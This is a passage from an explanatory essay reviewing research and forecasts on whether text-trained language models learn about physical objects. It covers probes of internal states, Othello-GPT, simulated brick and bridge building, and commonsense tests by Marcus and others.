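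The probes scored 0.88 for coordinates on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. They scored between 0.79 and 0.84 for the year a person died. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

Gurnee and Tegmark also noted that a model might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's latitude during its own training and put every French town in the middle of France, so the map would come from the probe, not the model. To check, they trained probes with whole countries left out. Errors more than doubled but stayed well below those expected by chance. The probes tended to place a missing country correctly in relation to the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the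 model had learned more than which country each place is in.

### The same probes on static word embeddings

Their study had no baseline from simple word patterns. Barenholtz (2026) supplied one in *World Properties without World Models*. He used the same places and people, with the same split between training and test names, but replaced Llama-2's internal states with static word embeddings. If a name had several words, he averaged their embeddings. Across three published sets of embeddings, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

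Word counts can contain this much geographic information because places in the same region are written about with similar vocabulary. For example, the embeddings of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places were closer to words like "ucla", the university in Los Angeles.

Llama-2 still did much better, so Barenholtz examined what gave it the advantage. He first tested guessing each place's location as the average coordinates of its country. This scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama-2 probes. For historical figures, knowing only the century of death gave an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because the deaths span nearly 3,000 years. A high R² on these names therefore mostly requires getting the country or century right.

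A map should also place cities correctly within a country, with Lille north of Marseille, for example. To test this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated what remained. Someone who knew only each city's country would score zero. He did the same for people within each century.

He also tried a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, because a static word embedding doesn't distinguish one Washington from another. Wikipedia2Vec's embeddings are also static, but each Wikipedia article has its own list of numbers, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares all of these on the names that have such a list. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2-7B.

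| Source of the numbers | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Order within countries | Median error | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article embeddings | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

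Article embeddings built from fixed word associations match Pythia on coordinates and come very close to Llama-2 on year of death, once someone has supplied the right article. No method ordered people well within centuries, and the best correlation was 0.14. The embeddings have an unfair advantage, because a language model has to work out which Washington a text refers to, and because the names came partly from Wikipedia. Pythia's median error is also half that of the embeddings, although their R² values are about equal.

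One of Barenholtz's further checks is more favourable to Llama-2 than the table is. He removed the part of Llama-2's internal states that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe could no longer locate places on the globe, but it ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the states shared with static word embeddings. So simple word associations don't seem to explain all of Llama-2's information about where places lie within a country.

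When whole continents were left out, every method failed, and Llama-2's probe did worse than guessing the average. Barenholtz concludes that a good probe score isn't enough to distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, and that Llama-2's advantage could come from richer associations or from something different in kind. He does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world.

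A probe that recovers an object's weight from a model's internal states would likewise show little without a baseline, since static embeddings already rank objects by weight to some extent. Researchers would also have to check whether the probe can order objects within a group, such as building materials, because it might only be separating building materials from cutlery.

### Distances between colours

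Another approach is to test whether a model's internal states for a set of words are related to one another in the same way as the things the words name. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tried this with colours. For each pair among 18 common colour words, the researchers measured how similar the colours look and how similar the model's internal states were after it read the two words in otherwise identical sentences. They measured how similar the colours look by their distance in a standard colour space with three dimensions (lightness, red to green, blue to yellow).

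The two sets of similarities were correlated, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In BERT, a text-only model, the correlation was 0.24 in the best layer and 0.19 on average. Abdou and colleagues conclude that a model can learn part of the structure of colour from text alone, and that language models capture this structure markedly better than simple word statistics do.

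Only the first conclusion is well supported. One of the study's baselines, a set of static embeddings called fastText, scored 0.23, about the same as BERT's best layer and more than its average one. A layer of another model, RoBERTa, reached 0.33 when given the colour words without a sentence, but the average over its layers was near zero in that condition. In a second test, where a probe predicted a colour's position in the space, BERT's best layer scored 0.76 and fastText scored 0.72. Most of the structure the study found in BERT was therefore available from static embeddings.

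### Two tokens for "book"

Researchers examined all of these models after training had finished. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead trained small networks from scratch to see how a connection between a word and a scene develops. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include the transcriber's notes on what is happening. They gave each word two separate tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing built into the network before training connected the "book" in a note with the spoken "book" any more than with the spoken "horse".

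In the test, a note might mention that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how much more probable the model made "book" as the next spoken word after this note than after one that mentioned a toy. Their measure, which they call grounding information gain, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the model gives "book" a probability of 0.08 after the matching note and 0.02 after the mismatched one (invented figures), the ratio is 4 and the gain is 2 bits. For each of 100 nouns, the researchers averaged the gain over ten such contexts and 99 mismatched words.

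The networks learned the connection. People talk about what is in front of them, so the two tokens for "book" often occur close together in the transcripts. Wu and colleagues compared the gain with this co-occurrence and concluded that simple co-occurrence statistics could not fully explain it. They traced the effect mainly to the middle layers, where some attention mechanisms carry information from the word in the note to the point where the network predicts the spoken word. An older type of network, which compresses everything it has read into one running summary, did not learn the connection.

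Ruling out simple counts does not rule out the more complex word patterns that a transformer can learn. The "scene" in these transcripts is text that a person wrote, so the network has learned to associate one symbol with another, which a reader of Harnad's Chinese dictionary could also do. Wu and colleagues report similar results with photographs in place of the notes. Using photographs is closer to symbol grounding, but the network is then no longer text-only. Neither version tests whether the network has learned anything about books, such as what happens to one left in the rain.

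### Editing a beaker and flipping a disc

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Researchers can check for this by changing the internal states and seeing whether the output changes. *More than Correlation* (2023) traces this approach through earlier studies. Gurnee and Tegmark did this on a small scale. When they fixed one of Llama-2's artificial neurons at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song or book appeared. When they switched off a different neuron, the model became less likely to predict "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". Those phrases were the ones most affected, so they don't show how much the model normally relies on that neuron.

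In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used such edits to study how two text-only models, BART and T5, represent objects that change in the course of a text. Some of their texts described beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A linear probe could often read a beaker's current contents from the models' internal states, even though the text gave only the original contents and the steps so far.

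The researchers then prepared two versions of a text, one in which the first beaker ended up empty and one in which the second did. In the model's internal states for the first version, they replaced the part that belonged to the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other version. The model's continuations then tended to fit a situation in which both beakers were empty, which neither text described.

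This result is hard to explain if the model was only continuing familiar phrases, because it responded to a combination of facts that no text had given it. The object-knowledge account requires something similar for bricks, a stored fact about an object that affects what the model writes next. But the beakers belong to a tiny artificial world, and the researchers had given the models extra training on texts about it. A model can follow the beakers by carefully tracking their contents, without knowing how real liquids spill or evaporate.

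Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a better-known experiment of this kind with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Probes could read from its internal states which discs lay where. When the researchers altered those states so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This happened even for positions that no real game could have led to, so memorised games can't explain it.

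Othello-GPT shows that a transformer can learn the state of a world from symbols alone when the symbols fully determine that state. This evidence is limited to a board game, in which a complete list of moves determines the position of every disc, and every move in the training data obeys the rules. Texts about bricks, however, leave out much of what readers already know, and some of them are wrong.

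### From orbits to forces

A model could keep track of a board and be unable to use it for anything except predicting the next move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this kind of limitation with planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the paths of planets very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

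F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet, to see whether it would generalize from them according to Newton's law. Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit these predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor given the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

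That comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, because a planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the path alone doesn't determine the force. The researchers allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the further training. The masses don't change within a system, so the transformer only had to learn how the force varied with distance, and it still failed.

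Vafa and colleagues also tested models on Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on 100 labelled examples and checked whether the models gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one without that training scored 0.71. But when the task was to judge which player had more discs, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75%, so training on moves had taught the transformer something useful about the board.

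One explanation is that the models tend to treat two boards as the same if they allow the same next moves. A model trained to write out the board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This explanation fits the results of the earlier edits to Othello-GPT, since a model that keeps only the parts of the board that affect the next move should change its predictions when a researcher alters one of those parts.

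A difference between two objects helps a text-only model predict the next word only if the difference affects what people write. Writers use much the same words for a solid brick and for one with holes through it, so the model might treat them as the same, although the holes make the second one noticeably lighter.

The orbit transformer wasn't trained on text, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models whose training text covered Newton: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without labelling these values as forces. The models had to predict the remaining values for five solar systems, and most of their predictions were poor. All three can surely state Newton's law, so their failure suggests that they didn't recognise where it applied or couldn't carry out hundreds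 of calculations, not that they hadn't learned it.

### Sorting objects by weight

To use this method on bricks, an examiner would first have to specify the facts the model is supposed to have learned, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A few numbers are enough for a planet, but the list for a brick on a paper cup would include the brick's weight and position, the cup's stiffness and whether the paper is wet, and it would be hard to know when the list was complete.

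A narrower test could use weight alone. The examiner sorts everyday objects into weight classes and gives each class a random made-up label, such as "vip" or "zot". The model sees a few labelled objects, described only by name, and labels the others. The examiner repeats this many times with new random labels, so that no text could contain the answers. A brick weighs roughly as much as a full two-litre bottle of water and about a tenth as much as a 25-kilogram bag of cement. If the model generalises by weight, it should give the brick the bottle's label more often than the cement's.

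A model could know how much all of these objects weigh and still group the brick with the cement, because sorting objects by use is sensible, and a person might do the same. The labelled examples should therefore include light and heavy building materials with different labels, to show that the labels don't depend on use.

If the model passed, researchers could look for the part of its internal states that represents the brick's weight and edit it, as Li, Nye and Andreas did with the beakers. Lowering the weight to that of a sponge should change the model's answer about whether the brick crushes an upturned paper cup, but not its answer about whether the brick burns. If both answers changed, the edit probably turned the model's representation of the brick into that of a sponge, instead of changing only the weight.

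## Plans and structures checked against physics

An examiner can also test a model by building what it describes. The model writes a plan or a list of parts, a person or a program arranges the objects accordingly, and the examiner checks whether they stay up. This can catch errors that a reader may accept, because an instruction like "place the brick securely on the cup" sounds careful even if the brick would fall. Blocksworld tests also check plans, but only against written rules that give the blocks no weight.

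Building everything by hand is slow, so most researchers use a simulator, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Others solve equations for the forces in the finished structure.

### Nine eggs and a laptop

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early, text-only version of GPT-4. They had asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. According to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, GPT-4 suggested putting the eggs on the book in three rows, with space between them, and the laptop on top of the eggs as a flat, rigid platform for the next layer.

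Resting a laptop on nine eggs is a clever idea, because a 1.8-kilogram laptop puts about 200 grams on each egg, far less than it takes to break one. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*, Microsoft thought the answer required knowledge of the physical world.

That conclusion depends on how the answer reads, though. Anyone who tried the quoted instructions with real eggs would soon notice that nothing in them stops the eggs from rolling off the book. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained that the paper itself called its approach subjective and informal. Outside experts couldn't repeat the test because Microsoft had used a different version of GPT-4 from the one released to the public.

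The puzzle is now a much less useful test than it was in 2023. Within two months it appeared in the New York Times and in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). Prompt Engineering Guide's *Physical Reasoning* prints the exact wording as a stock example, with code for sending it to GPT-4. The training data for any model trained since then may include the question, the answer and praise for the answer.

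An examiner could still use the idea by changing an object so that the published solution no longer works. Suppose a folded towel replaces the laptop. A model that repeats the published order will put the towel on the eggs and stand the bottle on the towel, without a firm base. A better plan puts the towel under the eggs to keep them from rolling and the book on top of them as a platform for the bottle.

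### Standing on a sphere

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics*, ran a similar stacking problem through a simulator. Someone who can jump one metre has to reach a platform two metres high, using two cubes, a cylinder and a sphere, each about a metre tall. The text-only models were ChatGPT and two sizes of LLaMA 2. LLaVA, which reads images, also got a picture of the scene.

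The smaller LLaMA 2 proposed putting a cube on the sphere and the cylinder on the cube. It also counted the sphere as half a metre tall, confusing its radius with its height. When the simulator applied physics, none of the objects stayed in place. A third of the objects stayed in place with ChatGPT's longer answer and half with LLaVA's, so giving LLaVA a picture didn't solve the problem. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy conclude that such models know facts about single objects, such as that balls are round, but fail to combine them into a plan.

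The study covers one puzzle and models from 2023, and its answer key is questionable. The key requires a staircase of three objects, but someone standing on a single one-metre cube could reach two metres with a one-metre jump. The larger LLaMA 2 lost marks for mentioning only one object in its one-sentence answer, although that answer may have been right. The simulator also chose random positions when instructions were vague, so a good but loosely worded plan could have collapsed by chance.

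### A language model that places toy bricks

The most detailed brick experiment uses LEGO-style bricks. In *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model, BrickGPT, to turn a description such as "a bench with a vertical back support" into a list of bricks that someone can assemble.

They started with computer models of objects in 21 categories, such as benches and beds, and reduced each one to a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells. An algorithm filled the shape with bricks of eight standard sizes, then repeatedly removed weak regions and rebuilt them. It produced over 62,000 structures, and the researchers kept the roughly 47,000 that their calculations showed were stable. GPT-4o wrote five descriptions of each object, based on pictures from 24 angles.

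Each line of a design describes one brick. For example, "2x4 (3,5,0)" means a brick two units by four, with its corner at position 3,5 on the bottom layer. The lines list the bricks from the bottom of the structure to the top, so a model can choose the next brick by predicting the next piece of text. Pun and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model, Llama-3.2-1B, on these lists and their descriptions.

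The stability calculation treats each brick as an object that gravity pulls down and its neighbours push, pull and grip. A structure can stand only if the forces on every brick cancel out, and so do the torques, which are the turning effects of those forces. If a long brick is attached at one end and sticks out into the air, gravity tends to tip it, and friction at the attached end has to prevent this. The program looks for a set of forces that balances the whole structure with as little strain as possible. If D is the largest friction force a brick then needs, in newtons, its score is

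(0.98 − D) / 0.98

where 0.98 newtons, about the weight of 100 grams, is the most friction a connection can provide. A brick that needs 0.49 newtons scores 0.5. One that needs more than 0.98, or whose forces can't balance at all, scores zero, and the structure counts as unstable.

BrickGPT checks its designs in two ways. If a new brick has a size that doesn't exist, lies outside the grid or overlaps another brick, the program rejects it and the model tries again. The stability calculation runs only when the design is complete, because many sound structures would fall over half-built. If any bricks are unstable, the program deletes the earliest one in the list and everything after it, and the model continues from there. It may do this up to 100 times, but half the designs needed no more than two rounds.

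The table gives results for 250 descriptions. A valid design has only permitted bricks, none of them overlapping.

| Version | Valid | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, no examples | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untuned model, five examples in the prompt | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no checks | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned, bad bricks rejected | 100% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuned, both checks | 100% | 98.8% |

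### Who deserves the credit for a standing bench

The checks raised the share of stable designs from 12.8% to 98.8%, so most of the physics in BrickGPT comes from the calculation rather than the language model. Pun and colleagues also used their brick-laying algorithm to fill shapes generated by another program, Hunyuan3D-2. No language model chose the bricks, and 75.2% of these designs were stable, a far higher share than the fine-tuned model achieved without the checks.

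Fine-tuning on the brick data contributed more than the rise from 1.2% to 12.8% suggests, because it also made the checks practical. Pun and colleagues ran the untuned model without the checks because it produced so many bad bricks that the program would have spent nearly all its time rejecting them. The tuned model's structures also differed from the closest ones in the training data, so it wasn't simply copying.

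It is unclear how much of this ability came from the original training on text. The fine-tuning adjusted only 3.4 million of the model's roughly one billion numbers, so Llama's knowledge of English probably helped it connect "bench" with a seat and a back. But that is knowledge of what benches look like, and the model could have learned from the brick lists alone that bricks usually rest on other bricks. Finding out would require training an identical network from scratch on only those lists and comparing the two models with the checks turned off. Pun and colleagues report no such comparison.

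The untuned scores are also out of date. *DailyBrick* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no special training on bricks, produced valid and stable designs every time. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, produced valid designs 87.9% of the time and stable ones 82.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with BrickGPT's, because the two studies used different tests. Zhang and colleagues call the runs single-shot but also list a success rate for GPT-6 Astra's repairs, so it may have had some feedback. Their step-by-step checks cover whether bricks fit and connect, but not behaviour that depends on forces. GPT-6 Astra may also have learned partly from images.

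The output format affects these results too. The standard file format for brick models gives each part's catalogue number and position but not what it connects to, and *BriConstrain* (2026) describes this format as difficult for language models to learn. *BrickNet* (2026) supports this. A model trained to write connections kept its structures connected for an average of at least 94 placements, while one trained to write positions averaged fewer than 50. This difference doesn't require either model to know more about objects than the other. A low score from an untuned model may therefore reflect trouble with coordinates. Even with a fine-tuned model of 27 billion parameters, *BriConstrain* uses geometric constraints to control what the model can write.

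### Building bridges by typing

In *BuildArena*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models build bridges, vehicles and rockets in Besiege, a construction game with realistic physics, without training them on any structures. The models worked entirely through text, typing commands to attach, rotate or remove blocks. After each command, a program worked out the result and described the structure so far, or explained why it had refused the command. The game then tested the finished structure, for instance by loading a bridge with more and more weight.

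Each model made 64 attempts at each task. The table shows the success rates of two text-only models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-3.1, and three models also trained on images.

| Model | Short bridge | Longer bridge | Four-wheeled vehicle | Rocket engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 59.4% | 78.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| Claude-4 | 7.8% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.7% | 4.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
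| DeepSeek-3.1 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 10.9% |

GPT-5 was far ahead, but the two text-only models did about as well as the other two models trained on images, and both built the short bridge much more often than Claude-4. If this kind of building required learning from images, the text-only models should have trailed all three. On the longest gap, only GPT-5 (10.9%) and ByteDance's Seed-1.6 (3.1%) ever succeeded. Xia and colleagues compare the models only with one another, so we don't know how often a person typing the same commands would fail.

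The models' most common building errors were putting a block where another one already was and attaching a block to a face that was already covered. In both cases the models lost track of the growing structure, which is hard to follow from written descriptions. These errors don't suggest ignorance of what blocks do. Problems with vision or motor control can't explain them either, because the models had no images to interpret and no robot arm to control. But the errors all occurred during construction, so they don't explain why some finished bridges collapsed under the load, which is where a poor understanding of weight or strength would matter most.

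Among the successes, several models reinforced their bridges with trusses, the triangular frames common in steel bridges, although the prompts contained no examples. Xia and colleagues infer that structural ideas learned from text carry spatial information. Descriptions of trusses are easy to find, so a model may have learned from them that bridges have trusses, but it still had to work out where each block went. DeepSeek-3.1 put wheels on a bridge to steady it, because wheels in the game brake automatically. Few texts can have described this use of wheels, even if the prompt mentioned the brakes.

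Adding an example of a very strong bridge to the prompt lowered GPT-5's success rate on the short gap from 85.9% to 65.6%, and GPT-4o's from 40.6% to 25.0%. Xia and colleagues think the models tried to copy the example instead of working out their own design. The result counts against the view that these models build well only when they have something to imitate, though it also shows how readily they imitate.

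When models received the results of failed tests on the short bridge, they corrected every failed attempt within five rounds. Such feedback is useful for engineering but makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that knows nothing about strength can still add blocks until the bridge holds.

### Robots that receive the answer in the prompt

Tests with robots are even harder to interpret. A robot may fail to stack a brick on a tin because the model's plan was bad, the camera gave the wrong position for the tin, or the gripper slipped. Researchers who want a working robot remove as many of these problems as they can, and in doing so they often remove the model's need to know about objects.

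In *Preference-Based Long-Horizon Robotic Stacking with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt gives the model the weight and stability of each object. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on simulated stacks of three to six boxes. A good stacking order shows that the model can use these figures, but it could do so without knowing what a box of tools weighs. In *Prompt-to-Product* (2025), two robot arms build BrickGPT's designs from real toy bricks. The same kind of force calculation checks the designs and guides the arms, so the finished object confirms that the calculation works but provides little evidence about the language model.

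*PhysMem* (2026) tests an image-trained model that directs a simulated arm to fit coloured bricks into a board, where some bricks have to go in before others. The model sees a picture of the finished arrangement but has to find the order by trial and error, so its later successes partly measure what it learned during the task.

Models given pictures can also judge stacks badly. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) showed models stacks of two to six objects from several angles and tested whether they could predict which would fall. None of the nine open models got more than 60% right. Accuracy rose slightly with the size of the model's language component, which might mean that some of the relevant ability comes from text. But larger language models also follow instructions better, and a model that misread the picture would fail however much it knew about balance. Giving the same models an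 accurate written description of each stack would separate these explanations.

### A test that isolates knowledge of objects

*ESI-Bench* (2026) includes a stacking procedure that comes close to a suitable test. For each question, a program randomly samples 200 types of household object, and GPT-4o picks two or three that someone could plausibly stack. A simulator tries every possible order and lets the objects settle. A layer counts as upright if it tilts by less than about 26 degrees. But the procedure rescales the objects to the same width so that only their shapes matter. A test of object knowledge should keep the real sizes and weights, because the model is supposed to know those too.

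The examiner would give one text-only model the same stacking problems in two forms. The first would only name the objects, and the second would also give their measured sizes, weights and shapes. The model would get one attempt at each, with no feedback and no program to correct it, and the examiner would build the result.

| Names only | Names and measurements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
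| Stands | Stands | The model supplied the facts itself |
| Collapses | Stands | It can plan but lacked the facts |
| Collapses | Collapses | It has trouble with planning or with the format |

The test should use objects that rarely appear together in puzzles. For example, it might ask for a way to stack a brick, a tennis ball and a steel mixing bowl with the brick on top. One solution is to turn the bowl upside down over the ball and put the brick on the bowl's flat base. Another is to keep the bowl upright with the ball inside and lay the brick across the rim, if the bowl is deep enough. An answer key might list only one of these, but both would pass a physical test, as would any other working solution the examiner hadn't thought of.

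Putting the brick on top also makes the simple rule that heavy things go at the bottom less likely to work. A program could apply that rule using static word embeddings, and the examiner could run it on the same problems to see how many it solves. A second version would replace the steel bowl with a thin paper one, which the brick would probably crush in either arrangement. A model that proposes the same stack for both bowls, without warning about the paper one, has ignored how weak paper is.

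People should take the test under the same conditions as the model, reading the objects' names and typing a plan without handling anything. Some would forget that the ball rolls.

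## Forecasts that text-trained models would fail on physical objects

Anyone who holds the word-pattern account can test it by naming a question that no text-trained model will ever get right. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named one on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

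LeCun accepted prediction as a way of learning. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called filling in missing pieces "our best shot at the moment", and he wanted machines to do it with video. He thinks babies learn how objects behave mostly by watching them, and that this is why a learner driver near a cliff knows where a turn of the wheel will send the car without having to try it.

The forecast failed quickly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. ChatGPT users also got the right answer from GPT-3.5, which was text-only. OpenAI says most of the training text for both models ends in September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answer from transcripts of the interview.

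LeCun was probably wrong about what text contains. A story in which a waiter wheels a trolley of plates to a table and serves from it makes no sense unless the plates moved with the trolley. But the question is also an easy one, because "push" and "move" often occur together. It even has exceptions. A brick keeps up with a table only if friction can give it the table's acceleration, a. The most that friction can supply is μmg, where μ measures the grip between the surfaces, m is the brick's mass and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The brick therefore stays in place on the table if

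ma ≤ μmg, or a ≤ μg

With a coefficient of friction of 0.5, a brick resting on a table slips if the table accelerates at more than 4.9 metres per second squared, whatever the brick weighs. An ordinary push stays well below that limit, but a hard jerk may exceed it. A better question would describe a brick hanging from the ceiling on a rope, a centimetre above the table. Pushing the table then leaves the brick where it was, and a model that relies on the association between the words "push" and "move" will wrongly predict that the brick moves.

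### Why better prediction might require knowledge of objects

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had already made the opposite forecast in 2020, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a network trained to predict text well enough would have to learn about the things the text describes.

Gwern's argument follows a model's errors as they shrink during training, measured in bits per character, the average surprisal of each character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Gwern puts people at close to 0.7. A good model still makes some errors that a person wouldn't, such as predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "melt". A model that predicted as well as people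 would have to stop making such errors, and Gwern asks on what grounds we could then deny that it understood.

A model might predict text about bricks by memorising sentences, but Gwern thinks memorising eventually stops working. Networks learn shortcuts first because shortcuts are simple. A list of sums is easier to learn than addition, but no network has room for every sum on the internet, so the simplest accurate predictor is eventually one that adds. By the same reasoning, a rule about heavy things and flimsy things should eventually predict text better than a list of sentences about bricks.

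The reward for learning any one fact is tiny, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once in every 10,000 characters a text depends on what a heavy object does to a flimsy one, and that knowing this raises the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.9. Each time, the model saves

log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits

which averages out at 0.000085 bits per character. A model could improve its overall prediction considerably without learning this fact.

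Gwern had doubts of his own. He called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him, because it felt like a magic trick. Learning the difficult things might have taken more text than exists, or the models might have gone on absorbing surface patterns for ever. GPT-3 persuaded him because it worked at a price that a company could pay. He quotes a formula for how a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls as developers spend more computing power, C, on training it:

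loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The scaling formula gives a loss, or prediction error, of 1.73 for the 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing used to train GPT-3, and 1.24 for a thousand times as much. Gwern asked what abilities that improvement would bring and answered, "I don't know." The formula forecasts prediction error exactly, but it doesn't forecast what a model would get right or wrong about bricks.

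### Nostalgebraist's forecast

In July 2021 nostalgebraist, the blogger who compared testing a model to putting food in a maze, accepted most of this. He agreed that prediction would keep improving with scale, and that a model that captured every pattern in text would have a large fraction of human abilities. But he saw no reason to expect those abilities soon, since most of them might depend on removing the last small amount of prediction error, which was far beyond what anyone could practically do.

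He forecast that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". Scaling would "de-noise" small models' existing strengths, making them more reliable and easier to use, but future models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. As evidence, he pointed out that GPT-3, given examples in its prompt, did about as well on most of OpenAI's tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller.

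When he published the draft that November, he added that he no longer fully endorsed it. He also corrected his statement that no one knew how to find out what GPT-3-style models could really do, because a March 2021 paper had described a promising method.

The record since then is mixed. GPT-3 could judge improvised uses, which BERT and RoBERTa could not do in the experiment about wet feet. This may not count as a new strength by nostalgebraist's standard, because nobody fine-tuned the smaller models on the task to see whether they already had the ability. The large improvement on disguised Blocksworld problems isn't a fair test of his forecast either, because it came from training in reasoning rather than from model size.

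### Trophies, grape juice and a table saw

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, preferred to test models on small everyday situations. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he gave GPT-2 the start of a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. GPT-2 completed it with a total of five. Its other completions included 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and a few drops of beer left behind by a broken water bottle.

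Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea he associates with John Locke, that a mind with almost nothing built in can learn what it needs from experience. He concluded that the idea had so far failed. In a footnote, he called it "absurd" to excuse GPT-2 for never having seen images, arguing that readers understand a six-word story about unworn baby shoes without a picture. But those readers have seen babies and shoes. The footnote does show that he blamed the network's lack of built-in ways of representing objects, space and time, whereas LeCun thought that text lacked the necessary information.

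That August he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published tests of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review, under the title *GPT-3, Bloviator*. When a prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. In another prompt, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis explained that such phrases often follow sentences like those in the prompt. They concluded that models like GPT-3 learn about text and not about the world. More data, they argued, would make the models' language more fluent but would not make their intelligence trustworthy.

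Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They had designed the prompts to be hard and dropped those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 went wrong on ordinary questions. But the paper provides a list of specific mistakes from 2020 that anyone could check for in the next model.

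### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander retested failed prompts on a newer GPT-3 in June 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He had noticed a cycle in which Marcus showed that a model failed at something trivial, a bigger model succeeded a year or two later, and critics then found something slightly harder. Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven right answers. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he scored it 4.5. For the prompt about a table, it now suggested taking the legs off. He also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI had not added the published answers by hand.

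The bet in the title was with a reader called Vitor about image generators. Alexander expected scaling to fix their confusions, and in 2025 he announced that he had won. He was more careful about language models, writing that Marcus might still be right that they lacked some kind of intelligence, but that none of Marcus's examples had identified it.

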